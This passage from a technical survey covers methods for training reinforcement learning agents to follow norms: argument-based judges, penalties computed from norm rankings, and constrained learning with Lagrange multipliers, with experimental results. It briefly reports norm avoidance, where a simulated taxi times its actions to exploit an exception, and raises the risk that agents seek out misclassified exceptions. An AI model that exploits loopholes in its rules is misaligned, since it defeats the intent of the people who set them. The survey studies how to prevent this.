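π-NoCCHIO builds on two earlier systems. In AJAR, by Alcaraz and colleagues, a separate judge for each moral value weighs arguments for and against what the agent has done. One version of the judge's score is the share of accepted arguments that favour the action, so two arguments in favour and one against give 0.67. AJAR combines these scores with the task reward, so a large enough task reward can outweigh them. Jiminy, by Liao and colleagues, lets avatars of the stakeholders argue about which actions an agent may take. In a smart home,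 for instance, the stakeholders could be a family, a manufacturer and the legal system. But Jiminy decides before the agent acts and doesn't learn from the consequences. π-NoCCHIO combines Jiminy's avatars with AJAR's judging after each action, and uses the combination to train an agent like Neufeld's.

For each norm, a component called the judge collects the arguments that fit the current facts and records which ones attack which others. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, and then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected. It repeats this until nothing changes. The norm is one of the arguments, and it applies if the judge accepts it.

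In Alcaraz's example, a taxi has stopped on a city road next to an almost empty car park. The taxi company's argument "the vehicle is a taxi" attacks the ban on stopping. The police argument "there is a parking spot nearby" attacks the company's argument. Nothing attacks the police argument, so the judge accepts it and rejects the company's. The ban therefore stays in force, and the taxi receives −1 for violating it.

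If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can decide between them. If the norm's status is still open, the judge treats the norm as not applying. An unresolved disagreement therefore favours the agent, as a missing priority does in the supervisor.

The avatars are needed only during training, so the stakeholders can keep their arguments out of the finished product. Investigators could reconnect them after an accident to see which norms applied and why. This makes a violation easier to explain, although it doesn't show why the agent learned to commit it.

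### Strict and relaxed ranking in the Taxi experiments

Alcaraz tested the system with a simulated taxi on a grid of 100 squares. The taxi earned 100 points for taking a passenger to a building. It could pick up one passenger on the road or another at a parking spot, where the extra time reduced its score by 5 points. It was forbidden to drive on the pavement, exceed the speed limit or stop on the road, though the norms on speeding and stopping had exceptions. Each agent trained for two million steps.

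One agent used a strict ranking. It considered only the actions with the fewest expected violations and chose the one with the highest expected task reward. Another used a relaxed ranking, which also allowed actions within a set margin of that minimum. Suppose three actions have 0, 0.2 and 1 expected violations and expected task rewards of 10, 15 and 20. The strict agent would choose the first action, and the relaxed agent, with a margin of 0.3, would choose the second.

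| Version | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | basic version | avoids violations and earns 77 of a possible 79 points |
| Taxi-B | waiting without a passenger is free; picking one up earns points | earns the maximum of 140.5 with no violations |
| Taxi-C | an operator sometimes enforces the speed limit despite an exception | follows the operator's changes |
| Taxi-D | a short stretch of pavement offers a shortcut | only the relaxed agent takes it, with one violation |

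The taxi's perfect score in Taxi-B involved norm avoidance. The taxi waited until evening, when an exception allowed it to drive fast, and the judge did not flag this because the exception applied.

The margin in Taxi-D was 1, enough to tolerate one violation. Because the margin applies again at every decision, an agent could use it more than once on the same trip, so it doesn't strictly limit the total number of violations. The developer also has to choose the margin's size, but it is a single number for the whole norm base, and it is measured in expected violations, which have a clearer meaning than points.

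These experiments show that an agent can learn from the judge's verdicts, but not that it does better than one with well-chosen penalties, because Alcaraz compared the two rankings only with each other. The norm base was also small, yet its three norms required ten definitions, such as what counts as being late, and five attacks between arguments. The developer didn't have to tune penalties but had to write much more than three violation conditions.

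### Extracting the arguments from data

Writing arguments by hand scales poorly, and a stakeholder who is a private user may lack the time or expertise to do it. Alcaraz therefore developed ARIA, an algorithm that builds a network of arguments from records of past decisions. Each record lists the facts of a case and whether a certain decision followed. For a norm about red lights, the records could describe situations at red lights and whether people treated the norm as applying.

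ARIA begins with a single argument for the decision. It then searches through possible networks, adding or changing one attack at a time, and ranks them by how few errors they make in predicting the recorded decisions. If two networks make the same number of errors, the one with fewer attacks ranks higher, since it is easier for people to read.

In tests on six standard datasets, ARIA learned from 70% of the records and predicted the rest with an average accuracy of 91.5%. A support vector machine, a common type of classifier, averaged 89.5% on the same datasets. ARIA's lead comes entirely from one set of heart disease records, on which it scored 79.3% and the support vector machine scored 57.8%. On the other five datasets, ARIA averaged 93.9% and the support vector machine averaged 95.9%. ARIA therefore loses little accuracy by using a model that people can inspect.

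The six datasets cover votes in the US Congress, medical diagnoses, flowers and wine, and none concerns norms. A seventh dataset comes closest, with 200 choices from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. ARIA reached 98.4% on it, with a network in which one factor was whether the people had been crossing legally.

An accuracy of 91.5% means about one error in every twelve cases. If the same accuracy held for exceptions to a norm, the errors would be systematic, and an agent could learn to seek out situations that the network wrongly classifies as exceptions. Alcaraz tested ARIA separately from π-NoCCHIO, so there is no evidence yet of how an agent would behave using arguments extracted this way.

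ARIA also finds only the exceptions to a norm, so the developer has to supply the norm itself, by hand or with a separate method for detecting norms in data. The developer needs records that describe each case in suitable terms.

### What the reasoning costs

The most obvious drawback is computing time, since the prover runs at every step of training. A single run is fast because the time it takes grows only in proportion to the number of facts and rules, but training can take millions of steps. Neufeld reduced the computing time by running the prover in advance on every combination of labels and actions and storing the violation counts in a table. Training the merchant for 3,000 episodes then took 0.02 seconds instead of 4.5. Building the table took about half a second, but the time saved in training made up for this by the 500th episode.

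However, the table doubles in size with every label the norms mention. Ten labels have 1,024 combinations and 30 have more than a billion, and these counts are multiplied by the number of actions. Large norm bases may therefore require a return to calling the prover during training. π-NoCCHIO's judge has a milder version of this problem. Alcaraz measured an average of 6 milliseconds to evaluate a network of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks. At that speed, two million training steps would add a little over three hours for each norm with a network of that size.

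Deadlines are harder to handle because the supervisor reasons about one state and one action at a time. Neufeld says it can't handle obligations that extend over time. It keeps no record of a pending duty, such as the merchant's duty to reach the market before sunset, so something outside the logic would have to supply one, as the automata do for the restraining bolt.

The rules for resolving conflicts have a similar gap. The superiority relation can decide between a rule that requires an action and a rule that forbids it, but it can't determine which norm the robot should break when it is running late and can keep only two of its three. This is because the norms don't contradict one another and conflict only in the robot's situation. Neufeld suggests handling such cases by giving violations different weights, which would mean choosing a number for each norm again.

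## Computing the penalties from a ranking of the norms

To weight violations differently, a developer has to choose a number for every norm, and few people could say whether a robot should lose 40 points or 400 for missing a deadline. It is often easier to say which of two norms matters more. Rodriguez-Soto et al. and Neufeld et al. have therefore developed methods in which the developer ranks the norms and an algorithm computes penalties that enforce the ranking.

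The algorithm for the civility game computed a single weight for all the ethical rewards, so it left their proportions as the developer had written them. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (2023), Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues gave each goal its own weight. The developer ranks the goals in a lexicographic ordering, in which no gain on a lower goal can make up for any loss on a higher one. The agent's job is one of these goals, and it may not come first.

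### From a ranking to penalties

Suppose the delivery robot has to bring a customer medicine before noon and should also stay off the grass. The deadline is the more important norm. Every route to the customer crosses at least one patch of grass, so the robot can't keep both norms. The table gives the task return and the average number of violations for four policies, ignoring discounting.

| Policy | Task return | Missed deadlines | Patches of grass crossed |
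|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the depot | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Crosses one patch | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Crosses a second patch on half of its trips | 60 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Crosses two patches | 90 | 0 | 2 |

The algorithm has to find a penalty r₁ for missing the deadline and a penalty r₂ for each patch of grass.

The method starts by computing the convex hull, which is the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. The policy that crosses a second patch on half of its trips isn't in this set. Its total return is 60 − 1.5r₂, while the average return of the policies that always cross one patch and always cross two is 65 − 1.5r₂, so at least one of them does better whatever the value of r₂. The other three policies are on the hull.

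A real task has far too many policies to list like this. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008. Ordinary value iteration computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, and repeats this until the values stop changing. The convex hull version keeps a set of vectors for each state instead of a single number, and each vector has one value per goal.

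The algorithm then sorts the three policies on the hull by the developer's ranking and takes the top one. Two of them meet the deadline, and the robot should learn the one that crosses one patch of grass instead of two, because it breaks the grass norm less often.

The last step is a linear program, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value of a sum under linear conditions. In the version that Neufeld and colleagues use, it minimises r₁ + r₂ on condition that the chosen policy beats every other policy on the hull by at least a small margin ε:

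40 − r₂ ≥ 90 − 2r₂ + ε (better than crossing two patches)

40 − r₂ ≥ −r₁ + ε (better than staying at the depot)

With a margin of 1, the penalties are r₂ = 51 for grass and r₁ = 12 for the deadline. The penalty for grass has to outweigh the 50 points the robot would gain by crossing a second patch. The penalty for the deadline can be much smaller because the robot already earns 40 points by making the delivery and needs only a little more to make crossing the first patch worthwhile.

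The more important norm therefore has the smaller penalty. If the developer reverses the ranking, the robot should stay at the depot, and the program returns almost nothing for the deadline and about 45.5 for grass, down from 51 even though the grass norm is now more important. A computed penalty depends on how much the agent could gain by breaking the norm and on what the other penalties already discourage.

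### Why such penalties always exist

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that, if the task has finitely many states and actions, any ranking of the norms can be enforced by some set of positive weights. One way to see this is to set the penalties from the bottom of the ranking up, making each one large enough that the smallest difference on its norm outweighs the largest difference on everything ranked below it.

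In the example, policies that differ on grass differ by at least half a patch, and task returns differ by at most 90 points, so any r₂ above 180 is enough. If r₂ is 181, the task return and grass penalties combined can differ between policies by up to 272 points, so r₁ can be 273. These penalties add up to 454, compared with 63 for the linear program.

One reason to keep penalties small is that large ones can stop an agent from learning its task (see the section on the number of norms). Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also assume that incentives cost the designer something, so they look for the smallest weights that work.

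However, the smallest penalties leave the least room for error. The right policy's return is only one point higher than those of the next-best policies with penalties of 12 and 51, but 70.5 points higher with penalties of 273 and 181. An agent that learns by trial and error estimates returns only roughly, so it might settle on the wrong policy when the difference is one point. The developer can require a larger margin, but the ranking doesn't determine how large it should be.

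Weights also can't produce every policy a developer might want. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) notes that trying different fixed weights can only find policies on the convex hull. This limit doesn't matter for a strict ranking, because the policy it selects is always on the hull. But no pair of penalties would make the robot cross the second patch on half of its trips, which a developer might want as a compromise between speed and tidiness.

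### The time needed to compute the hull

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that had to reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumps. They ranked safety first, comfort second and reaching the destination third. The hull contained 14 policies. The policy with the highest return for reaching the destination scored 10, but it drove over bumps and sometimes hit pedestrians. The policy selected using the ranking did neither and scored 6.

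Safety ranked first, but the algorithm gave it a weight of 0.55, compared with 0.75 for comfort and 1 for reaching the destination. Hitting a pedestrian and driving over a bump each scored −10 before weighting, so the car was trained with a penalty of 5.5 for the pedestrian and 7.5 for the bump.

These weights aren't necessarily the smallest possible. The linear program in this study minimised the weighted return of the selected policy. That policy broke neither the safety norm nor the comfort norm, so its return was 6 whatever the weights for those norms. Neufeld and colleagues avoid this problem by minimising the sum of the penalties.

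In a later version of the work, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) report that the car's behaviour changes with the order of the values.

The 2023 study measured the amount of computation required, using an artificial world in which each goal adds a dimension to a grid. The table shows the results for grids with seven squares along each dimension.

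| Goals | States | Time to compute the hull | Time per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 5.8 seconds | 2.4 milliseconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 48.8 seconds | 2.9 milliseconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 11.6 minutes | 5.9 milliseconds |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours | 21.0 milliseconds |

From four goals to seven, the time increased by a factor of about 3,000 and the number of states by a factor of 343. The time per state rose only about ninefold, so most of the extra time came from the larger grid. With two squares along each dimension, even nine goals took at most ten seconds, because that grid has only 512 states.

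More norms can still mean more states for a restraining bolt, since each norm with a deadline doubles their number.

The hull doesn't depend on the ranking, so when the ranking changes, the algorithm only has to re-sort the policies and re-solve the linear program. With seven goals, these two steps together took about a hundredth of a second. A developer who is unsure how to rank two norms can therefore compute the penalties for both orders and compare the policies.

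### Ordered normative restraining bolts

In these studies, the developer still wrote the reward for each goal by hand, such as the −10 for a bump. Neufeld and colleagues removed this step in 2025 by combining the method with the normative restraining bolt. In their ordered normative restraining bolt, the developer ranks the norms and supplies a violation condition for each. Every violation counts as −1 towards that norm's own total, and the algorithm computes how much each total should weigh against the task reward.

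They prove that if every state has an action that is best for all the norms at once, some policy minimises the discounted number of violations of every norm. When some state has no such action, the ranking is used to select the policies with the fewest violations of the top norm, then, among those, the ones with the fewest violations of the next norm, and so on.

In one test, the travelling merchant had two conflicting norms. The more important was to reach the market before sunset, and the other was to stay out of dangerous areas. Every route to the market passes through one dangerous area, and a second lies on a route with more resources. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for being in danger. With these penalties, the merchant walked through the first area, avoided the second and reached the market in time.

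The penalties follow the same pattern as in the delivery example. The penalty of 57.5 has to outweigh the extra resources on the more dangerous route. The merchant also incurs this penalty in the first dangerous area, but what it earns at the market presumably offsets most of it, so a small penalty for missing the sunset is enough to keep the merchant moving.

In another test, which used the pacifist norm base, the smallest sufficient penalties were 2.9 for being in danger and 67.7 for failing to unload when attacked there. In 2024 the researchers had set these penalties by hand, through trial and error, at 5 and 120, which are 1.7 and 1.8 times as large as necessary. The excess did little harm, since the merchant learned the intended behaviour with both pairs of penalties. The order of the two norms made no difference, because the merchant can unload its goods without adding to its time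 in danger.

The same norm against being in danger needed a penalty of 57.5 in one test and 2.9 in the other, probably because a pacifist merchant loses its goods when bandits attack and so has little to gain from a dangerous route. The researchers also used a setting that forced the merchant to move towards the market, which kept it from circling near home. In any case, a developer can't compute a norm's penalty once and reuse it in another norm base.

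Computing the penalties for the sunset test, which had two norms and a small map, took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and less than 256 GB of memory. The other tests ran on a computer with 16 GB. In the worst case, the hull contains a policy for every way of assigning actions to states, which is about 30 billion policies for five actions and only 15 states. Real hulls can be far smaller (the car's has 14 policies), but Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires a lot of computation. The penalties have to be computed only once, before training.

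### Switching norms off

With the original normative restraining bolt, any change in the norms meant training the agent again. The ordered version keeps a separate estimate Q for the task and for each norm. To choose an action, the agent adds them up:

Q(s,a) + f₁r₁Q₁(s,a) + f₂r₂Q₂(s,a) + … + f_N r_N Q_N(s,a)

Each Qᵢ is the negative of the expected discounted number of future violations of norm i. The switch fᵢ is 1 while the norm is in force and 0 otherwise. Setting f₁ to 0 removes the first norm from the agent's decisions without changing what the agent has learned, and setting f₁ back to 1 restores the norm. The remaining norms may need different penalties, so the developer may have to solve the linear program again, but doesn't have to recompute the hull. The merchant's permission to extract wood could begin after 15 steps because norms can be switched this way.

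The wood test is an easy case because the merchant benefits from the permission with a single action. Suppose the delivery robot may not enter a park, and crossing the park takes ten steps. If the robot's estimates assume that after the next step it will behave as it did in training, then its estimate for entering the park is the value of taking one step inside and turning back. This brings no benefit, so after the developer switched off the norm, the robot would still go around the park and would need more training to discover the shortcut.

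Switching also works only for norms included in the training. A new norm needs a violation condition and an automaton, which change the states the agent learns from. The developer then has to compute a new hull and train the agent on the larger problem.

### When a strict ranking is the wrong instruction

Even penalties that enforce a ranking perfectly can produce useless behaviour. If avoiding collisions ranks above everything else, a self-driving car stays in its garage because every trip carries some risk. The ranking itself causes this, so a better way of computing penalties would only keep the car in the garage more reliably.

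Under a strict ranking, the size of a risk makes no difference. If a trip has a one in a billion chance of a collision and staying in the garage has none, the car stays in the garage, even if that means breaking lower norms such as a duty to pick up passengers on time. Neufeld and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that this happens often in complex environments, where an agent can rarely eliminate the risk of breaking its most important norm.

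They propose a softer ranking. After training, each policy gets a grade, which adds up how well it does its task and how well it keeps each norm. With two norms, the grade is

task score / highest possible score + b × K₂ + b² × K₁

K₁ is the share of possible violations of the more important norm that the policy avoids, and K₂ is the same share for the less important norm. The number b, which is at least 1, determines how much more each rank counts than the one below it. Two norms can share a rank. If b is large enough, the policy with the highest grade is the one a strict ranking would choose, so Neufeld and colleagues keep b small.

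The table applies this to three invented policies for the car. The car's more important norm is to avoid collisions, and its less important one is to pick up passengers on time.

| Policy | Task | K₂ (on time) | K₁ (no collisions) | Grade, b = 1 | Grade, b = 10 | Grade, b = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the garage | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 100.0 | 1,000,000 |
| Drives carefully | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 2.85 | 110.3 | 999,951 |
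| Drives recklessly | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.90 | 101.0 | 901,001 |

The reckless policy wins when b is 1, the careful one when b is 10, and the garage when b is 1,000.

### Searching for the penalties

During training, the agent still learns from the task reward and a penalty for each violation. The grade can't replace the penalties because the agent never receives it; it only helps the developer choose among trained policies. Neufeld and colleagues therefore search for the penalties that lead to the policy with the highest grade, without computing the hull, which would be infeasible for Pac-Man.

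They use the search described earlier, which runs 100 trials with five agents each. In every trial, each agent plays 1,000 games, and the program grades the average result. After the last trial, the developer keeps the penalties with the highest grade. For the ban on eating ghosts alone, the search produced a penalty of 1,637, about eight times the 200 points that a ghost is worth.

Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, use a different kind of search for groups of agents that gather resources and should help one another survive. They first train the agents with a method that always puts the ethical goal ahead of each agent's own goal, which shows what ethical behaviour looks like in that environment. They then use binary search, which repeatedly halves a range of values, to find a weight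 for the ethical goal that makes this behaviour the best choice for agents that learn from a single combined reward. Because the method finds only one weight for the whole ethical goal, it doesn't set separate penalties for different norms.

### Results in Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues tested the penalties they had found by training 20 new agents for each norm base and having each agent play 10,000 games. They used two learning algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and deep Q-networks (DQN). When the only norm was a ban on eating ghosts, PPO agents ate 0.005 ghosts per game and DQN agents ate 0.009, compared with 0.06 and 0.19 for agents trained with two existing methods. The existing methods trained on fewer games but needed an abstract model of the game for planning. When eating blue ghosts was allowed, agents trained with the better existing method ate 0.03 forbidden ghosts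 per game, about as many as PPO agents (0.024) and fewer than DQN agents (0.053).

The harder norm bases include the duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, which ranks above the ban on eating ghosts. Without any norms, PPO agents missed this deadline in 73% of games and DQN agents in 65%.

| Norms | Algorithm | Games with a missed deadline | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
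|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline only | PPO | 5.6% | none forbidden | 83% |
| | DQN | 12.1% | none forbidden | 82% |
| Deadline; eat no ghosts | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 82% |
| | DQN | 40.6% | 0.09 | 18% |
| Deadline; eat only blue ghosts | PPO | 4.8% | 0.40 | 86% |
| | DQN | 17.3% | 0.21 | 89% |
| Deadline; eat no ghosts; pause for a turn after eating one | PPO | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90% |
| | DQN | 11.9% | 0.86 | 77% |

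PPO found a compromise between the deadline and the full ban, but DQN mostly didn't. DQN did far better with all three norms than with two, although the third, a contrary-to-duty obligation to pause after eating a ghost, might be expected to make the task harder.

DQN can therefore learn to eat one ghost despite the ban. The search had used PPO to choose the penalties for both norm bases, and they happened to suit DQN in only one case. A developer who changes the learning algorithm may have to search for the penalties again.

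A single search may also miss better penalties. Where blue ghosts are allowed, Neufeld and colleagues report an alternative set of penalties for DQN that reduced missed deadlines from 17.3% to 7.8% of games and forbidden ghosts from 0.21 to 0.05 per game, while the average score fell by about 40 points. With b = 10, this result would have the higher grade. Five agents per trial may be too few for a reliable comparison, since agents trained with the same penalties can turn out quite differently.

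The researchers also trained DQN agents on images of the game instead of a list of its features. These agents learned the ban on eating ghosts and, less reliably, the deadline. Training failed to produce good policies for the norm bases that combined the deadline with a ban. Neufeld and colleagues think the deadline was too hard to learn because the penalty for missing it comes long after the agent passes up a ghost, while the penalty for eating one is immediate.

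### The cost of a search

If each trial must finish before the next begins, the 2,500 core-hours calculated earlier for one norm base take about three weeks, even with all five agents training at once.

Simpler norms need less training. Training on the ban on ghosts alone took 2.5 million steps instead of 20 million, so its search would take about 310 core-hours if training time is proportional to the number of steps. At the same rate, the searches for all six norm bases in the study would take roughly 10,000 core-hours. The researchers also ran 12 trials per norm base beforehand to find out how much training each needed.

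A search of 2,500 core-hours takes a thousand times as much computing as the merchant's sunset test, but it works in an environment where computing the hull would be impossible. It also needs little of the developer's time.

The search is less flexible than the exact method, however. When the ranking changes, the program can reuse earlier trials by recalculating their grades, but they may not include one that suits the new ranking well. Norms are also harder to switch off, because standard software for deep reinforcement learning combines all rewards into one and leaves the trained agent without a separate estimate for each norm that a developer could remove.

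### What the developer still decides

Both methods need a violation condition for every norm and a labelling function that supplies the facts. An algorithm can't detect a wrong condition from the penalties. If the condition for the grass norm were also true on gravel paths, the linear program would compute the penalty that keeps the robot off gravel too.

The developer also has to rank the norms. The ordered restraining bolt requires a complete ranking, although Neufeld and colleagues say it could allow some partial ones. Ranking ten norms could take up to 45 comparisons, but only the order of norms that conflict affects behaviour. The sunset norm and the danger norm conflict only because of where the dangerous areas are on the map, so a developer may not know in advance which comparisons matter.

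The softer ranking also requires the developer to choose b. When b is 10, an increase of one percentage point in K₁ counts as much as an increase of ten points in K₂. Because K₁ and K₂ are shares of the possible violations, the relative weight of single violations also depends on how many are possible. Pac-Man can miss the deadline once per game but can eat up to four ghosts, so one missed deadline counts as much as eating 40 ghosts, not the ten a developer might expect from b alone.

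Neufeld and colleagues tried other values of b for the norm base that allows eating blue ghosts. With higher values, the agent missed slightly fewer deadlines but ate many more forbidden ghosts. Its average score also rose, since each ghost earns points. They consider the lower values better overall, but someone who cared only about the deadline could reasonably disagree. The ranking of the norms is the same for higher and lower values, so it doesn't determine which are better.

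The grade also uses averages, which hide how violations are spread across games. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* points out that average returns and violation counts can't distinguish a goal for each episode from a goal for the average. An agent that eats one ghost in every game has the same average as an agent that eats four ghosts in every fourth game and none in the others. For the conflicting norms, Neufeld and colleagues separately counted how often PPO agents ate more than one ghost, which was in 5.6% of games. A developer who wants to limit such games has to include them in the grade and decide how much they should count.

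## Setting limits on violations instead of penalties

A developer who ranks the norms doesn't have to choose penalties, but finding penalties that enforce the ranking can still take hundreds of training runs. The developer can instead limit how often the agent may break each norm, such as "enter the road on red on at most 10% of trips", and let the training program adjust the penalties while the agent learns. The developer doesn't have to convert these limits into points.

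### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process is a learning problem in which an agent maximises one reward while keeping other expected quantities within stated limits. Let T(π) be the expected task return of policy π, Dₖ(π) the expected number of violations of norm k per trip, and ℓₖ its limit. The agent should learn the policy with the highest T(π) among those for which Dₖ(π) ≤ ℓₖ for every norm.

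A common way to solve this, according to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), is to combine everything into one sum, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = T(π) − λ₁(D₁(π) − ℓ₁) − … − λ_N(D_N(π) − ℓ_N)

Each λₖ is a number of at least zero, called a Lagrange multiplier, and acts as the penalty for norm k. Training alternates between two steps. The agent learns from the task reward minus λₖ for each violation, as it would with fixed penalties. The program then measures how often the agent breaks each norm and updates the multipliers:

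new λₖ = max(0, λₖ + η(Dₖ(π) − ℓₖ))

The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. The step size η determines how fast.

Suppose the delivery robot meets a red light on every trip and gains 14.4 points by crossing without waiting. It can also gain 6.5 points by cutting across grass, and neither decision affects the other. The developer allows red-light violations on 10% of trips and grass violations on 20%, and sets η to 5. In each round, the robot learns the best policy for the current multipliers, so it breaks a norm on every trip if that norm's multiplier is below the gain from breaking it, and never if it is above.

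| Round | Red-light multiplier | Crosses on red | Grass multiplier | Crosses grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always | 0 | always |
| 2 | 4.5 | always | 4 | always |
| 3 | 9 | always | 8 | never |
| 4 | 13.5 | always | 7 | never |
| 5 | 18 | never | 6 | always |
| 6 | 17.5 | never | 10 | never |

The red-light multiplier ends up cycling between 14 and 18.5, and the robot crosses on red in one round out of ten. The grass multiplier cycles between 6 and 10, and the robot crosses the grass in one round out of five. Both averages match the limits, although the developer never had to calculate the 14.4 or the 6.5. If the company doubled the reward for a handover, further training would raise the red-light multiplier to about 28.7 without any change to the limit.

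However, every policy in the table breaks each norm either always or never. To break a norm on exactly 10% of trips, the robot has to choose at random, and Roy and colleagues note that the best policy in a constrained problem may have to be random. A neural network's policy changes more gradually than this robot's, but stopping the training at a bad moment can still leave a policy that exceeds its limits. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) warn of the same problem in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*. Their algorithm produces a mixture of policies that meets the limits on average, but a single policy in it may badly exceed them. They address this by counting only the excess over a limit, so that one policy's good behaviour can't make up for another's violations.

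In theory, the method finds the best policy within the limits if it has unlimited data. Proofs about multipliers often assume that some policy stays strictly below every limit, and the analysis in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) does too. A limit of zero violates this assumption because no policy can have fewer than zero violations. The multiplier can then only rise, so the developer again ends up with a very large penalty and the problems described earlier.

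### Five limits in the arena

Roy and colleagues developed their version of this method for the arena game in which their grid search over penalties had failed. They set five limits:

| Behaviour | Largest permitted share of steps |
|---|---|
| Not looking at the marker | 10% |
| Being off the ground | 40% |
| Standing in lava | 1% |
| Exceeding the speed limit | 1% |
| Having too little energy | 1% |

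A developer can express limits as percentages by using indicator costs, which are 1 on a step where the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of steps with that behaviour. With other kinds of cost, the developer may first have to train an agent without limits to find out which values are normal.

They also normalise the multipliers so that the multipliers and the weight of the task reward always add up to 1. To test this, they required an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and replaced this requirement with a feasible limit after 7.5 million steps. Training remained stable with normalisation, but without it the multiplier kept growing and the agent's performance collapsed.

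Under each of the five limits alone, the agent learned to obey the limit and reach its goal within 3 million steps. Under all five together, it obeyed the limits but still failed at the task after 10 million steps. It had settled on a trivial behaviour that broke none of them, and it couldn't begin to learn the task without breaking some. Normalisation made this worse, because large multipliers left almost no weight for the task reward.

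The researchers solved this by adding a constraint that the agent reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes. The agent then learned to do the task and meet all five limits. It learned faster when the multiplier for this constraint could also raise the weight of the ordinary task reward. *Constraints as Rewards* goes further by setting the task reward to zero and specifying the whole task through constraints.

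Roy and colleagues then tried a much larger map with mountains, multi-storey buildings and pads that throw the agent into the air. They dropped the speed limit, kept the other four, tightened the lava limit to 0.1% and required success in 80% of episodes. The agent met these requirements but needed up to 50 million steps. This is evidence that the method works in a more complicated world, but not with more norms.

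The developer still has to choose some settings, such as how often to update the multipliers. The researchers found that very frequent updates based on old data made the multipliers overshoot. But each setting applies to all the norms, so this work doesn't grow with the norm base. The computation does grow, because each constraint has its own neural network to predict future violations.

### Obligations with a required probability

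Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a logical formula as the constraint. They state norms in Expected Act Utilitarianism, a logic of what an agent ought to see to. The content of each obligation is a formula of probabilistic computation tree logic, which can require that something happen with at least a certain probability. For example, the delivery robot might be obliged to see to it that, with probability at least 0.9, it delivers its parcel without first entering the road on red.

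In this logic, agents ought to bring about whatever results from acting optimally according to some measure of value separate from the task reward. The developer doesn't have to write this measure down, because the algorithm works directly with the formula.

The algorithm requires the probabilities of all transitions. It begins with a policy that satisfies the formula and then goes through the states one by one. For each action, it calculates the probability of fulfilling the norm if the robot takes that action and follows the current policy afterwards. It discards actions for which this probability is below the required level, and switches to the best remaining action if this increases the expected task return. It stops when a full pass through the states leaves the policy unchanged.

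Makarova and Abbas prove that the algorithm always stops at a policy that satisfies the formula and that no permitted change at a single state can improve. A policy that differs in several states may still be much better. In one test, the algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26.0 when the best was worth 78.7. Random choices among permitted actions sometimes helped, but for one kind of formula, at most 42 out of 100 runs found the best policy. The test problems had only four and six states.

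The algorithm also can't fully guarantee that the final policy satisfies the formula, because it checks each state separately. Suppose the robot has an unavoidable 5% chance of violating the norm at its first junction. At the second, it has no chance of a violation if it waits and an 8% chance if it hurries. If it waits, the whole trip is lawful with probability 0.95. Hurrying passes the check at the second junction because 0.92 is above the 0.9 threshold, but it lowers the probability of a lawful trip to 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874, which is below the threshold. To prevent this, the algorithm would have to recheck the probability from the start of the trip after each change.

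### More limits at once

Theoretical results suggest that limits scale far better than a grid of penalties. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) gives a bound on the amount of data sufficient to guarantee a nearly optimal policy, which grows in proportion to the number of constraints. An earlier bound grows only with the logarithm of that number, but faster with the number of states.

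Eaton and colleagues also prove a logarithmic result for the number of training rounds. They study fairness between groups of people, where 20 yes-or-no attributes define more than a million overlapping groups, though their experiment had only three groups. Their algorithm avoids going through every constraint, but it needs a procedure that can find the one the agent violates most. For a few hundred handwritten norms, that procedure could check the whole list.

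Experiments with neural networks are less encouraging. In *CORMA*, Ni, You and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots from recorded data with either two constraints (a boundary and a maximum speed) or three (a minimum speed as well). They reported the highest ratio of cost to limit, where a value above 1 means that a cost exceeded its limit. For three methods with Lagrange multipliers, on the two tasks tested both ways, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.25 with two constraints and between 1.71 and 2.88 with three. Ni and colleagues explain that different constraints can require conflicting changes to the same network. Some of the increase may also be because the minimum speed is hard to meet even on its own.

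Their own method trains a separate model for each constraint to predict how much reward is achievable within that limit, and another model to combine the predictions. It stayed within all three limits in all eight tasks that had three constraints. Unlike the usual multiplier methods, it can also adapt to new limits without retraining.

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) applied limits to a model that plans a car's route from camera images. They required it to obey each of three driving rules in 99% of scenes. The table shows the share of real test scenes in which the model complied.

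| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% |
| Fixed weights, all equal | 90.8% | 66.1% | 90.0% |
| Fixed weights, tuned by hand | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% |
| Any violation makes the score zero | 89.7% | 80.0% | 94.7% |
| Limits, their new method | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% |
| Limits, an older method | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% |

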